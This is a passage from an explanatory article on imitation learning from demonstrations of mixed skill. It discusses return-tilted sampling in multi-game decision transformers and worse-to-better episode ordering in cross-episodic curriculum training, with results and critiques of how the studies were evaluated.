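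At each step, the model receives the last four game frames and the accompanying actions and rewards. It first predicts the return, the total reward from that point to the end of the game, and then an action given that return. The training data contain the true return because the games have already ended. In a rollout, the return is not yet known, so the model has to choose one.

If the model drew the return from its own prediction, its play would reproduce the mixture of skill in the data. Lee and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to ask which returns an expert would get:

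P(R | expert, history) ∝ P(R | history) × P(expert | R, history)

They don't train a network to estimate the last factor. They assume that it grows exponentially with the return, so the program draws R with a log-probability equal, up to a constant, to

log P(R | history) + κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

R_low and R_high are the ends of the scale, −20 and 100 in these experiments, and κ, here 10, sets the strength of the tilt. After the program draws a return, the model draws an action that fits it, and the procedure repeats at the next step.

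Suppose the model gives a return of 20 a probability of 95 percent and a return of 80 a probability of 5 percent. The tilt multiplies the odds of the higher return by e⁵, or about 148, so the program chooses 80 in 89 percent of cases. If the recent play looks so poor that the model gives 80 a probability of only 0.1 percent, the program chooses it in 13 percent of cases. Even with this strong tilt toward expert play, a bad enough record can still lead to a low target and weak actions.

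A single model reached 126 percent of human-level performance, averaged over the middle half of its scores across the games, compared with 101 percent for the training data. Models trained on one game at a time did better. The researchers trained each version only once because of the expense. They report that imitating the data without the tilt did not consistently produce expert play.

These results show that the tilt works, but they tell us less about whether the model infers who is playing. Four frames contain little evidence of skill, and the predicted return also depends on how favorable the position is. The tilt may also make the model too cautious, because the predicted return reflects how the recorded agents would have continued. Douglas and colleagues described the same problem in models asked to play like a winner. Luo and colleagues add that asking for a high return can only select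 behavior that is in the data.

Later work has kept the general approach. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) trained on 20 Atari games with the same kind of records, and *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) addresses how to set the target return. Researchers could test for skill inference directly by giving a model a longer history and comparing the returns it predicts from the same game position after skilled play and after clumsy play.

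Lee and colleagues contrast their method with another model from the same period, which learned only from near-optimal play and needed a recording of an expert as a prompt. Such a prompt resembles a clean opening in the expert-and-novice game. The tilt requires a score instead of a recording.

### Ordering the demonstrations from worse to better

Lock-in happens because poor play in the data usually comes before more poor play. *Cross-Episodic Curriculum for Transformer Agents* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) changed this pattern by rearranging the data.

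One experiment used recordings of people controlling a simulated robot arm, with 90 recordings from each of three groups that the dataset's creators had labelled worse, okay and better operators. Each training sequence joins one to five recordings from each group, ordered from worse to better. The network learns to predict each action from everything it has observed so far, including earlier recordings. Because the operators improve over the sequence, poor control in the earlier recordings is evidence that better control will follow.

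The network's memory carries over between episodes in rollouts too, so it starts a new attempt with its own previous attempts in its history. The researchers let it play several episodes to fill this history. They tested it on lifting a cube and on moving a can from one bin to another, and compared it with an otherwise identical network that could not use earlier episodes. The table also includes a recurrent network trained by ordinary behavior cloning.

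| Success rate | Lifting a cube | Moving a can |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered episodes | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Same data, no access to earlier episodes | 75.9% | 99.3% |
| Recurrent behavior cloning | 100.0% | 96.0% |

Access to earlier episodes made a large difference only on the cube task, which the ordinary recurrent network also solved completely. These figures are the best success rates at any point in training, and when several methods score near 100 percent, the tasks are too easy to show which method is better.

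Three maze tasks provide stronger evidence. Their episodes came from artificial agents during training, not from people. When Shi and colleagues' agents had no access to earlier episodes, their success rate fell from 65.2 to 35.0 percent in one task, from 50.9 to 20.0 percent in another, and from 38.2 to 3.8 percent in the hardest. The comparisons with other methods are less reliable because Shi and colleagues scored their own agents on the best consecutive quarter of their test episodes, to give credit for improvement during testing, but averaged the reinforcement-learning agents' scores over all test episodes.

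Success in the mazes fell when histories were too short or too long. The researchers suspect that very long histories make training unstable, which is a separate problem from lock-in. On the robot tasks, they left past actions out of the network's input because including them made it fit the recordings too closely. The network could therefore infer an operator's skill only from how the arm moved.

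The network may not have learned to expect improvement. Earlier episodes might help only by providing more examples of the task. In one maze experiment, success fell when the researchers used fewer levels of difficulty with the same amount of data, which suggests that gradual progress matters. But dropping a level also removes some kinds of maze from the training data. A cleaner test would train one network on the same episodes in shuffled order and another on them ordered from better to worse. If order matters, the network trained on the reversed order should get worse from one attempt to the next. Shi and colleagues did not report either comparison.

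Ordering can't replace good demonstrations. When the robot episodes came from a learning program instead of people, the method succeeded in only 32 percent of attempts with the cube and 30 percent with the can. The method also requires someone to rank the demonstrators. Shi and colleagues suggest ranking recordings by how quickly the operator finished or by the order in which a person made them, since operators improve with practice.

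In these sequences, play improves from one episode to the next. The operator stays the same within each episode, so a clumsy start still predicts a clumsy finish. A policy trained this way might play better on its next attempt, but little in its training would lead it to recover in the middle of the current one. To learn that, it would need episodes in which someone starts badly and then plays well.
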